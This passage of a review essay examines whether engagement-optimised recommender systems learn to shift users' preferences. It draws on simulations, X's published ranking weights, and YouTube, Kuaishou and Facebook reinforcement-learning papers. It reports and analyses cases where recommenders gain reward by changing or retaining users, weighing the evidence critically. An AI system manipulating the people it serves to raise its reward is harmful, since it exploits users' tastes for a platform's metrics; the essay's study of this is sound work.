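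They deliberately leave motive out of their definition of manipulation. A recommender manipulates a user, on this definition, if her preferences change during use and the change increases the platform's revenue. The definition applies whether the change was a means of raising revenue or a by-product, so a high score can't show that training rewarded the change.

It also covers some influence that doesn't change users' preferences. In one test, users choose between forms of transport by time and price. A slow, cheap option attracts more clicks when it appears beside one that is slower and more expensive, which marketers call the decoy effect. SetRank, a model that considers the whole list at once, learned to exploit decoys more readily than DeepFM, which scores each item separately. But a user who falls for a decoy hasn't come to prefer slow transport, and chooses as before once the decoy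 is removed.

Another test comes closer to planning. Users have a limited time budget, and good documents use it up more slowly. In each of up to 20 rounds, the recommender shows one document from one of ten topics. The planner is a formula rather than a learner. It scores a document by the total clicks expected from staying with that topic for the remaining rounds.

| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on initial favourites | Preference shift, from 0 to 1 |
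|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by initial interests | 0.363 | 0.669 | 0.002 |
| Click predictor | 0.373 | 0.528 | 0.007 |
| Click predictor that tracks recent clicks | 0.383 | 0.320 | 0.014 |
| Planner | 0.386 | 0.280 | 0.020 |

The planner got fewer clicks than the ranking by initial interests for the first nine rounds and more from the tenth. The measured shift in preferences was tiny, although the pattern looks like what a planner would produce by giving up early clicks to change users' preferences. The planner could also gain clicks by showing better documents, which kept users from running out of time and leaving, since users who had left counted as not clicking.

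*Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences (2025)* shows how large such a gain can be even when tastes never change. In its example, a user leaves after the first recommendation she dislikes. Half the users like one category 95% of the time and the other half like it 10% of the time, while everyone likes a second category about 80% of the time. A myopic recommender can't tell the groups apart at the start, so it shows the second category and gets 4.01 likes per user on average. Always showing the first category gets 9.55, because the users who like it stay for a long time and the rest leave almost at once. So when a long-horizon recommender beats a myopic one, the difference is weak evidence that it has changed anyone's preferences, because it may only have retained the users who already liked what it shows.

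The click predictors in the table were trained only to predict accurately, but half their training data came from the planner, and the version that tracked recent clicks ended up behaving much like the planner. In Zhu and colleagues' other tests, too, data collected by a more manipulative strategy generally produced a more manipulative model. A company that replaced a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one might therefore keep some of the old system's effects for as long as it trained the new one on the old logs.

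Zhu and colleagues also fitted simulated users to real data, including logs from NetEase's games. Ranking by initial preferences gave a click rate of 0.44. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.55 and cut the share of clicks on favourites from almost 100% to 57%. They conclude that real users can be manipulated, but the users in this test were simulated. The preference-shift score was also already 0.65 under ranking by initial preferences, compared with 0.77 under reinforcement learning, so most of the measured shift happened without any attempt to maximize clicks.

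This is likely because the simulator defines a user's preferences as whatever the model predicts from her past clicks. People who click on three puzzle games are likely to click on a fourth, often because they liked puzzles all along. When a recommender gets a simulated user to click on three puzzle games, the model therefore predicts that she likes puzzles. The score counts this as a change in her preferences, and would do so even if clicking had no effect on real players' tastes.

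### Users played by language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to simulate users. The model gets a description of a person and a record of what that person has seen, then generates the person's clicks or item ratings.

*SimUSER (2025)* tested whether such users respond to exposure. Its 50 simulated users scrolled through pages that offered only action and horror films, then rated 500 randomly chosen films. They tended to rate the overrepresented genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages, and very different genres lower. This is a good way to measure a preference shift because the ratings cover a broad set of films that the recommender did not select. But the recommender was fixed, so the test shows only that these users' preferences can drift. It did not test whether a recommender that learns would take advantage of this.

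It is harder to know whether people's preferences drift in the same way. A language model whose memory holds 50 pages of action and horror films may rate those genres higher because that seems to fit the character it is playing. The researchers consider the result a successful replication of the exposure effect from psychology and call for validation on other datasets.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon? (2026)*, simulated users periodically reflect on what they have watched and update their own profiles, and their new choices feed back into the recommender. A language model, rather than an equation, determines how their tastes change. This allows for richer behaviour but makes the rule behind those changes harder to state.

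*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks (2026)* surveys several studies that put such users into simulated social networks and compare recommendation algorithms. It cites evidence that language models can reproduce some patterns in human survey answers. But a test of manipulation needs them to reproduce how a particular person's opinions change over months, which is harder than reproducing how opinions are distributed at one moment. *Beyond Action Imitation (2026)*, which builds simulated users for advertising, argues that most existing ones learn mainly to imitate actions and that this limits how well they capture preferences.

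### How much the designs assume

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users (2024)* says researchers can model changing preferences with a rule borrowed from earlier literature or one learned from data. Borrowed rules vary widely, as the catalogue in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another (2024)* shows, and the two main simulations of planning assume nearly opposite ones. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users come to like whatever fills their feed. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's, users react to opposing content by becoming more committed to their own side. A recommender that kept showing right-wing posts to left-wing users would therefore move them to the right in the first simulation and strengthen their left-wing views in the second. The recommenders in both simulations learned to increase their reward by changing users, which suggests that the general result doesn't depend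 on one theory of how preferences form, but any prediction about how a real recommender would change its users does depend on the theory chosen.

Most of these users also cannot avoid the recommender's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users (2025)* shows how this affects where their opinions end up, on a scale from −1 to 1. A user who always clicks, and whose feed always promotes the position u₀, ends up at ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀, where x₀ is her original opinion and η measures how strongly she holds to it. If she starts at −1, the feed promotes 1 and η is 0.4, she ends at 0.2, slightly in favour of something she had firmly opposed. If she gradually cuts back her use instead, her opinion returns to −1. Users in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics (2024)* can also turn down a recommendation and find something for themselves.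 A planner would get less reward from pushing users like these.

The simulations also made the learning problem easy. To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues gave their recommenders exact statistical estimates of each user's current preferences and rewarded them with expected engagement, which removed the noise of individual responses. The learner in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation had to learn from clicks alone, but the effect it needed to find was large. Distinguishing a click rate of 0.40 from one of 0.75 takes about 30 observations of each, while distinguishing 0.06 from 0.07 takes about 9,500 by the same standard. The effect also appeared within 30 posts, and the learner's records included the number of opposing posts shown. None of these experiments tested whether a learner can find a small change in taste that builds up over months, among thousands of other things that affect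 clicks.

They also tested few planning horizons. Carroll and colleagues compared discount factors of 0 and 0.99, and Kasirzadeh and Evans used only 0.999. With the 10% backlash assumed above, showing the first opposing post increases the recommender's total discounted reward only if the discount factor exceeds about 0.88 per recommendation. As in the example of videos A and B, a moderately far-sighted recommender would therefore not use the strategy.

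These experiments settle one part of the dispute by showing that standard algorithms rewarded only for engagement can learn to change users because doing so increases the reward, even with no instruction to do so and no representation of users' opinions. They also suggest that longer planning horizons increase the risk, since the shifts grew when Carroll and colleagues lengthened the horizon and changed nothing else. But they can't show how often deployed recommenders behave this way. That depends on how malleable people are, how far ahead the recommender is trained to plan, and what easier ways it has to increase engagement, all of which researchers choose in a simulation.

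Engineers are also starting to train recommenders on simulated users. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation (2026)* builds a simulator from logged data, including users who give up and leave, because collecting feedback from live users is expensive. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation (2026)* trains policies against a frozen model that predicts how each user will engage. If the simulated users have fixed tastes, a policy trained on them can't learn to change tastes on purpose, however long its horizon. If the simulator has learned from logs that people click more on what they have already clicked, the policy can learn to exploit that pattern even where the earlier clicks don't cause the later ones. It would then give up immediate clicks to try to change real users' tastes, without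 succeeding.

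## Company papers on short-horizon rankers and the goals people set

Most of the recommenders that large companies have publicly described predict how a user will react to each item now, rather than planning ahead as the simulated ones do. People at the company decide how much each reaction counts. *Recommender Ecosystems* (2024), by Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz of Google Research, describes most research and practice as "local, myopic optimization" of recommendations to individual users.

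Wu, Zhao and colleagues describe YouTube's system in *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) and mention that Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou combine separate predictions of user behaviour with a formula. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Twitter's ranking in April 2023 was based on predictions of ten types of engagement, and journalists reported in 2021 that TikTok's used predicted viewing time, likes and comments. These sources describe particular systems and don't measure what share of all recommendations comes from myopic rankers.

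The predictions usually come from a multitask model, a single neural network with a separate output for each behaviour. Engineers train each output on a different label from the log, such as whether the user clicked, how long she watched or whether she liked the item. The outputs share much of the network, so what it learns from plentiful clicks helps it predict rarer actions such as comments. Each label records what the user did with that item, typically soon after seeing it.

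### The weights X published

X, formerly Twitter, has released more of its ranking code than its competitors. In notes to a May 2026 release, X (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network used in language models, that takes a user's recent engagement as input and estimates the probability of 15 actions for each candidate post. A post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities. The 15 actions are all things a user might do on seeing the post, and they don't include returning to the app the next day.

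In August X added the weights it uses in production. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article in the Russian trade press, lists them. Some of the main ones are:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

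Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take the action. X explained this in a comment in the code to correct readers who had concluded the day before that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a typical viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post, the like term adds 0.025 to the score, while the report term subtracts less than 0.012. The size of a weight therefore reflects how rare an action is as well as how much X cares about it.

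*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough, counts about 60 predictions in the August code, including how many seconds someone will look at a post. These too concern the user's response to the post on screen. Following an author is a partial exception, because it changes which posts the system retrieves for that user until she unfollows the author. But the formula credits only the follow itself, so any value X expects from her later visits is counted only if whoever set the follow's weight at 4 allowed for it.

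Outsiders can learn less from the code about how the trained model behaves. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, warned that one release was less transparent than it seemed. Earlier versions had openly contained special treatment of Elon Musk's posts, whereas a bias in the newer system could be inside the trained transformer, where nobody can read it directly. X's August release added training code, synthetic data and smaller configurations for people to experiment with. With these, outsiders can see what training rewards, which matters most for whether an incentive is present, but not what the production model has learned from real users.

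### Bandits that try out new items

Companies have long used contextual bandits, mostly to learn about items with little data. In 2010, researchers at Yahoo described a bandit called LinUCB that chose the news story to feature on the site's front page, with a click on that visit as its reward. For each story, it estimated the chance that a given visitor would click, added a bonus that grew with the uncertainty of the estimate, and chose the story with the highest total. In a replay of 33 million logged events, it got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored who the visitor was.

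Boutilier and colleagues cite the Yahoo work and call this kind of exploration common. X's code includes a bandit for posts that few people have seen, although it is off by default. It draws a like rate for each new post at random from a range of plausible rates, then promotes the post with the highest draw. Suppose one post has 2 likes from 20 views and another has 100 from 1,000. Both have a like rate of 10%, but the draws for the first vary far more. The first post will beat a well-tested post with a 12% rate about half the time, while the second almost never will.

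Even when its bandit is off, X moves one little-seen post from a small account up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. YouTube's ranker sometimes moves a random candidate to the top of the list. X's bandit counts only immediate likes, so its exploration can show which posts people like but not which posts profitably change their preferences.

### Generative recommenders

Some newer systems replace retrieval and ranking with a single model that generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes Kuaishou's OneRec, which produces a whole list of videos at once and costs 10.6% as much to run as the chain of models it replaced. After training OneRec on logs, Kuaishou tunes it against a reward model, a separate network that scores its suggestions.

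The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) calls this tuning reinforcement learning, but the procedure is closer to a contextual bandit than to the long-horizon planners in the simulations. OneRec proposes videos, the scoring network gives each one what Kuaishou calls a P-Score, and training makes highly scored proposals more likely. The P-Score combines predicted reactions to a video into one number, as a ranking formula does. No user watches anything between the proposal and the reward, so there is no later behaviour for training to credit. Later behaviour could affect the reward only through the P-Score, if Kuaishou trained the scoring network on what users did afterwards.

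People at Kuaishou then judged the result by how users behaved. In live tests, tuning with the P-Score raised watch time by 0.21% on the main app and 0.71% on a lighter version. It also raised time in the app by 0.26% and 0.22%, respectively, and slightly increased the number of videos people viewed. In preliminary trials, reinforcement learning had raised watch time by 5 to 6% but cut video views by almost 14%. The model had no part in choosing between those outcomes, which required deciding what the app was for.

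In 2024, Meta described its own generative recommender, which treats a user's history as a sequence of items and actions and learns to predict what comes next. Such a model might learn that people who watch one chess video often go on to watch dozens, and would then rank chess higher for someone who had just watched one. Training a predictor on a fixed log doesn't reward it for starting people on chess. But a model that reacts quickly to recent behaviour can speed up the retraining loop, because one click made out of curiosity affects the next feed before the model is retrained.

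### How companies choose the weights

The models in most of these systems account only for the current item, so any consideration of the future has to come from the weights and from the people or procedures that set them.

People can set a ranker's goals by hand. In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a boost for posts and replies from mutual follows (people who follow each other). He explained that the replies section felt like "a battleground with people you don't recognize" (Engadget, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). The August code contains a similar boost, which raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutual follows.

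These weights change often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written after Twitter released an earlier version of its code in 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a personal web page on that release, lists a weight of 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author engaged with. A like had a weight of 0.5, the same as in August 2026.

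By December a like was worth 0.708. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who goes through every release with an AI model, traces the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and finally −55.72. The first two steps are increases of exactly 10%, and the last is 5%. The round percentages suggest that someone set the weight by hand, although an automatic search can also move in fixed steps. Mick reads the latest change as a higher penalty, and it is higher than the week before. Relative to a like, however, the penalty has fallen since August, from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

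According to Twitter's notes to the code, engineers first set the 2023 weights so that each predicted action contributed about equally to the score on average, then adjusted them periodically to improve platform metrics. The starting weights were therefore not based on any particular view of what was good for users or for Twitter, and the later adjustments depended on which metrics the company was tracking.

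#### Tuning on live users

Companies can automate those adjustments. Wu and colleagues name Bayesian optimization as one of the standard methods, and YouTube used it before 2024. Engineers give several groups of users different weights and record a chosen metric for each group, such as time spent. A statistical model then estimates the metric for untried combinations of weights, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The procedure picks new combinations whose estimates are good or very uncertain, tests them on users, and repeats.

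This is an outer loop, so it can reward effects that the click predictors' training does not account for. For example, if the metric is visits over the following month, weights that favour habit-forming posts can score best because users develop a habit of visiting.

#### A weight that stands for the future

An analyst can also derive the weights from past data by measuring how strongly each action correlates with later use of the app. Suppose she compares otherwise similar users and finds that those who commented on a post opened the app on 0.30 more days in the following week than those who didn't. For a like, the difference is 0.02 days. She uses these differences as weights, so a post's score estimates the extra days of use it brings.

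The system has to rank a recipe and an argument about parking:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 0.30 | Score if a comment is worth 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 20% | 0.5% | 0.0055 | 0.0045 |
| Parking argument | 8% | 2% | 0.0076 | 0.0036 |

With the analyst's weights, the parking argument ranks first, even though far more people would react to the recipe. The model predicts only likes and comments, but the ranking now favours later use.

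Suppose that 0.20 of the 0.30 extra days arise because commenting gives people a taste for arguing, which brings them back. If commenting had not changed their tastes, the analyst would have found a difference of 0.10 days, and the recipe would have come first. So the system shows the argument because of the preference shift it produces, and that shift is a means to more use. This is true even though no model in the system was trained on a later reward and the analyst may not have known why commenters return.

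The 0.30 may also not reflect any effect of commenting, since people who were going to use the app more anyway tend to comment more. It is hard to identify otherwise similar people from logs. If commenting has no effect, the weight promotes arguments without bringing anyone back, and only an experiment that varied the weight would reveal the mistake.

Even an accurate weight adds the same amount for every likely comment, regardless of who the user is or whether the comment will change her. A ranker that uses such a weight cannot follow the strategy of Kasirzadeh and Evans's learner, which gave up clicks early to get more later, because it gives a low score to a post that nobody reacts to, whatever the post's long-run effect on people.

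#### YouTube's learned formula

YouTube has since replaced its tuned formula with a learned one, so later rewards do enter part of its training. Wu and colleagues' system takes the short-term predictions as inputs and orders the videos by

score = [ P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) ] × lift

P(click) is the chance the user clicks the video when she reaches it in the list, and P(leave) is the chance she gives up on the list at that point. Lift is the total discounted reward that follows a click minus the total that follows if she leaves. Suppose one video has a 30% chance of a click, a 10% chance that she leaves and a lift of 4. Its score is 0.75 × 4 = 3. A second video with a 20% chance of a click, the same chance that she leaves and a lift of 6 scores 4, so it goes first.

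The ranker assigns a value to a user leaving the list of recommendations, because she may well watch something from another part of YouTube later. When engineers set that value to zero, rewards from recommendations beside the video being watched rose by 0.2%, but the total across YouTube fell by 0.46% because the ranker was taking viewing from the rest of the site.

The learned formula beat the tuned one by 0.21% on YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction, and a better model of how people move down a list added 0.66%. Both figures come from live tests that lasted roughly a week. YouTube trains the formula on what users did over the past few days, so it can credit a video for more viewing that week but not for a change in taste that leads to more viewing months later. The network is also small by current standards, with roughly 10,000 parameters, which limits how finely it can distinguish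 between users' futures.

### What people knew when they changed the goal

Employees choose the goals that the models serve, usually with the company's future in mind. The best-known case is YouTube's move from clicks to watch time around 2012. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find two explanations in the literature and in YouTube's statements. The first is that ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, whereas people who kept watching had presumably found something worth their time. The second is that watch time and session length convert into advertising more directly than clicks do. Gamba and colleagues think both can be true.

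YouTube expected some initial loss from the change. Cristos Goodrow, who ran the company's recommendation engineering, wrote in 2021 that views immediately dropped by 20%. A ranker trained on clicks would not have given up those views, and the change would have failed a short test judged on views. The people who approved it accepted the immediate loss because they expected viewers to get more out of the site and keep using it.

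Watch time is nevertheless an immediate response when a model predicts it for one video. Session length covers a slightly longer period, since it includes whatever the user watches next. A company that trains a model on session length or uses it to judge launches can end up favoring videos that lead users to watch others, and some of that extra watching could come from a growing taste for those videos. According to Gamba and colleagues, it remains unclear whether watch time tracks what people value, because some videos hold attention without seeming worth it afterwards.

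Facebook changed its goal in January 2018 to what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg said publicly that the change should be good for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, that staff were also responding to a decline in users' interactions with one another. The new scoring gave a like 1 point, a reshare or an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30.

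Facebook's researchers later found that publishers and political parties were making their posts angrier and more sensational to attract comments. In 2020, staff limited part of the scoring for posts about politics and health. According to an internal note, the company would not extend the fix to other topics if that materially reduced the interaction measure.

By then Facebook knew that the goal it had set was leading publishers and political parties to change what they posted, and it weighed the harm against the metric. This is good evidence that people at the company looked ahead and that the metric constrained their response, but weaker evidence that readers' preferences changed. A feed can become angrier because its sources post angrier material, even if readers would still choose the same posts as before from the same list.

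#### Surveys and quality signals

Companies have also tried to add measures of what people value. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trains models to predict how everyone else would answer. The main reward in Wu and colleagues' system is satisfaction with each watch. X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey. Meta lets users tap "Show more" or "Show less" on a post. According to Meta's *Ranking and content*, this temporarily raises or lowers the ranking score of that post and posts like it.

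Milli and colleagues point out that platforms rarely have survey answers, so they still rely mostly on engagement. Surveys also don't protect against preference shifts, since a viewer who has come to love conspiracy videos will rate them highly.

X has tried a more direct correction. In November it added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to its description of the reply-bait label, predicted replies to a labelled post don't count towards the post's ranking. Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule is in force. If it is, people at X noticed that their ranking weights encouraged reply bait and removed the reward for it, a change that nothing in a myopic ranker's objective would lead it to make.

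### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

Ranking for engagement can show users content they don't want without changing what they want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues measured this mismatch among 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, marking how angry or happy each one was, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

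| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

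The figures are in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets in the chronological feed normally vary. By common standards, the effect on expressed anger is moderate and most of the others are small. People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so on politics, time spent conflicted with what people said they wanted.

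A myopic ranker could produce this pattern with no incentive to change anyone's preferences, as long as angry political tweets get more replies. The study compares two lists at a single moment, so it cannot show whether preferences shifted. Milli and colleagues also note that the ranking influences whom people follow, so the chronological list already reflects some of its past effects. Their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

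Milli and colleagues had expected Twitter's engagement ranking to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test how rankings affect whether users come back. The ranking did make readers somewhat happier (0.12 standard deviations), but it also made them angrier (0.27) and slightly sadder and more anxious. If retention tests had been steering the ranking towards pleasant feeds, their effect was limited.

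The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. Most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly fell. A platform that switched to ranking by stated preferences might therefore influence people too, by showing them fewer opposing views, though a larger pool of tweets could include civil ones from the other side that people would accept.

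### Chosen goals or selected influence

The simplest reading of this record is that people choose engagement goals for commercial reasons, short-horizon models optimize for them, and any change in users is a by-product. This reading fits what the published models are trained on and explains Milli and colleagues' results without further assumptions.

Another reading treats the whole company as the optimizer. Vendrov and Nixon, writing on the EA Forum, described thousands of engineers using machine learning to raise easily measured metrics such as clicks, time spent and daily users. If a company keeps whichever version retains the most users, it may end up with versions that change people in ways no one planned. They named addiction and political radicalization among the results, but conceded in a note added in 2021 that the evidence for such harms was weak and speculative.

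Companies' use of metrics to tune and judge recommenders is well documented. Twitter adjusted weights to improve its metrics, Kuaishou measured time in the app, and YouTube launched its learned formula because a satisfaction measure rose. But we lack evidence that the winning versions won by changing users' preferences. Better predictions raise the same metrics, and so does keeping video creators on the platform, as an example from Boutilier and colleagues shows. Two creators share eight viewers, five of whom prefer the first creator and three the second, and each creator needs at least four viewers to stay. A myopic system sends all the viewers to their favourite creator, so the second creator quits and three viewers are left with videos they like less. Sending the second creator one nearly indifferent viewer from the first creator's five keeps both. Over a long test, that version would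 win on satisfaction without changing anyone's tastes.

Tests as short as YouTube's also mostly miss slow changes in what people like. Many small launches could together cause such a change without any test measuring it. The change would be a by-product, though, unless the gains it later brought had influenced a decision to launch.

Selection for influence is most plausible in lasting settings that affect everyone, such as the weight given to comments, especially when a company chooses those settings using measures of later use. The parking argument shows that this requires little foresight. Selection is a much less plausible explanation for campaigns tailored to change a particular user, because neither a myopic model nor a single weight can carry one out. Managers could also keep a goal because they know that changed users are worth more to the company. The accounts of YouTube and Facebook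 show managers considering whether people would come back and what publishers would post, but not how to change people's tastes to increase profit.

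## Company papers on long-horizon reinforcement learning

YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest and Kuaishou have all tested recommenders that learn from rewards arriving hours, days or weeks after a recommendation, and Tencent has tested one that optimizes for rewards through the end of a session. Some platforms have therefore gone beyond predicting the next click, although such systems seem to be a minority. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls field applications of reinforcement learning rare outside games, robotics and language models, and finds few of them adequately documented. How much the published systems support Russell's argument depends on how far ahead they optimize, what they record about the user and how much of the recommendation pipeline they control.

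### YouTube

The best-documented early case is a YouTube system that Minmin Chen and colleagues described in 2019. It is one of several programs that nominate videos at the retrieval stage, before a separate model ranks them. According to the *Survey*, the system keeps a running numerical summary of the user's watch history and gives each of roughly a million videos a probability of being nominated. It trains with REINFORCE, the method Krueger and colleagues used in their game, but with a longer horizon. Training raises a video's probability in proportion to the rewards that followed it over the next 4 to 10 hours.

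Other recommenders produced much of the log, so Chen and colleagues had to correct for videos that those recommenders showed unusually often. They also adjusted for the fact that the system nominates many videos at once. The training signal for a logged video is

[ π(a|s) / β(a|s) ] × K(1 − π(a|s))^(K−1) × R

Here π is the probability that the new policy picks video a for a user in state s, β is the same probability under the policy that produced the log, and R is the later reward. K is the number of videos drawn, 16 in production. The middle factor is about 15.8 for a video with a probability of 0.001 and about 0.6 for one with a probability of 0.2. Training therefore promotes promising videos that the policy rarely picks, rather than adding probability to those it already picks often. Adding this factor raised watch time by 0.85%. The test varied this factor and not the horizon, so the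 gain doesn't measure the value of planning.

The first factor corrects for the choice of the logged video, but the rewards in R also depend on what other recommenders showed afterwards. If a video makes someone receptive to a topic and those recommenders never show that topic, the log contains no later clicks to credit to the video. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to several later choices in a music-listening session. Its reward is 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the fraction of the track played, with a discount factor of 0.9. On a public dataset, the longer correction gave a higher estimated reward than the one-step version, but the researchers did not test it on live users.

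Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, modified YouTube's homepage ranker, which combined several predictions, including a video's expected immediate engagement. They replaced that prediction with an estimate of total engagement, including on later visits, up to an undisclosed number of days. The system discounts by elapsed time, multiplying engagement at time t₂ by γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c), where t₁ is the time of the recommendation and c sets the time scale. If γ were 0.9 and c were one day, engagement two days later would count for 81% of its value, however many times the user had visited in between.

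Their method, SlateQ, takes its name from "slate", the term for a list of recommendations. It values a list as

Σ P(the user picks video i) × Q(i)

where Q(i) is the long-term value if she watches video i. This assumes that only the video she picks affects her, so SlateQ can't credit a thumbnail that changed her mind without a click.

YouTube tested SlateQ for three weeks on a small share of users. The production ranker used for comparison had the same network design and the same inputs, including each user's history and past responses, but it predicted only immediate engagement. Users who got SlateQ's recommendations spent more time engaged per session. This test is the closest live equivalent to Carroll and colleagues' comparison of discount factors, although they used simulated users, whose preferences they could also measure.

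Ie and colleagues considered that recommendations might change users. In their simulation, watching something usually strengthens an interest the user already has, and they describe a tradeoff between early engagement and "nudging a user's interests" towards topics with better content. The best long-horizon method produced 174.6 units of engagement per user, compared with 166.3 for the myopic method. Better content also kept simulated users from running out of time, so the gain may have come from longer sessions, changed interests or both.

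### How retraining becomes planning

Ie and colleagues point out that repeatedly retraining a recommender with long-term labels is a form of policy iteration, a standard way to find the policy with the highest long-run reward. Each new model estimates what every video is worth if the system that produced the latest logs keeps making the recommendations afterwards, a step called policy evaluation. The ranker then shows the videos with the highest estimates, which changes the policy, and the next model evaluates the changed policy. Retraining a click predictor, however often, does not make it plan for long-run reward.

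The earlier example with videos A and B shows the difference. The user clicks on A with probability 0.10, while the probability for B starts at 0.06 and rises by 0.01 with each showing. Suppose a company starts with a myopic ranker, which shows B only to people who have already seen it at least five times, perhaps through exploration. The company then retrains the ranker with long-term labels. In the table, estimates are assumed to be exact and ties go to A.

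| Retraining round | Earlier showings needed before the system shows B, discount factor 0.9 | The same, discount factor 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic start | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a user who has seen B three times still gets A after the first round of training. Showing her B would get 0.01 fewer clicks now, and the current ranker would go back to A afterwards, so B's estimated value is 0.99 discounted clicks and A's is 1.00. In the same round, though, the ranker learns to show B to people who have seen it four times. In the second round, the estimated value of showing her B rises to 1.80, because the system will now keep showing it. After five rounds, which take less than a week with nightly retraining, the system cultivates a taste for B in newcomers.

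With a discount factor of 0.7, the process stops after three rounds and newcomers keep getting A. A click predictor would stay in the top row forever. So a retraining loop with long-term labels optimizes over users' later behaviour, even if each round changes the existing policy only slightly.

A real loop also needs enough exploration for some users to reach every stage, and its estimates are noisy. Ie and colleagues describe their live test as a one-step improvement on the existing policy, which corresponds to the first round in the table. They note that in the simulation, repeated rounds with some exploration would keep improving the policy.

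YouTube's later system, the learned ranking formula described in the previous section, comes closer to the full loop. Wu and colleagues launched it on the Watch page, where recommendations appear beside a video, and then on the Home and Shorts pages. Each version trains on about 1% of traffic, using what people did after receiving that version's own recommendations. Its inputs include user features, such as demographics, and video features, such as topic. It could therefore learn that, for a certain kind of user, a topic tends to lead to more satisfying viewing over the next few days. Its small network and lack of a detailed viewing history leave it poorly equipped to plan a long sequence of recommendations for one person.

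### Notifications at Facebook

Facebook has used Q-learning to decide which notifications to send to people's phones. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) explain in *Horizon* that the older system predicted clicks and meaningful interactions, and missed effects that appeared long after the decision. The Q-learning system estimates the total later reward from sending a notification and from dropping it, and sends it if the reward from sending is higher by a large enough margin. The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. A notification adds little reward if the person was about to open the app anyway, so the system may drop it even if she would have clicked.

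The system decides only whether to send each notification, based on features of the person and the notification. An automatic controller keeps its overall sending rate near that of the old system. So the system could strengthen some people's habit of checking Facebook by choosing whom to notify and when, but not by sending everyone more notifications.

A second model handled notifications to people who run Facebook pages. Facebook trained it on several weeks of data so that it could identify administrators who would stay active if they kept getting notifications. It improved daily, weekly and monthly measures without reducing the quality of the notifications. Activity can rise because notifications build a habit in administrators or because they remind them of something they want to do anyway.

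Horizon, Facebook's software for training reinforcement learning systems, includes a tool that checks whether a problem needs reinforcement learning. It looks for a recorded feature that the system's actions change and that predicts reward. If there is none, engineers can use a bandit instead. Everitt and colleagues later published a similar test for a control incentive, which looks for a chain of causes from the decision through some variable to the reward. Facebook's engineers treated such a chain as a sign that they had set the problem up properly. The feature could be harmless, such as the time since someone last opened the app, or it could be an interest that notifications had strengthened.

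In a live test, the push-notification model initially performed as well as the old system, then outperformed it over the following days as the model retrained on its own data. Policy iteration or growing habits among the recipients would produce this pattern. Gauci and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that a learner trained on another system's logs gives unrealistic values to actions that are rare in those logs, and corrects these errors once it trains on its own data.

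### Learned ranking weights at Tencent and Kuaishou

Tencent and Kuaishou kept their existing predictors and used reinforcement learning to set the ranking weights. Unlike weights set by hand or by Bayesian optimization, these can differ for each user and request.

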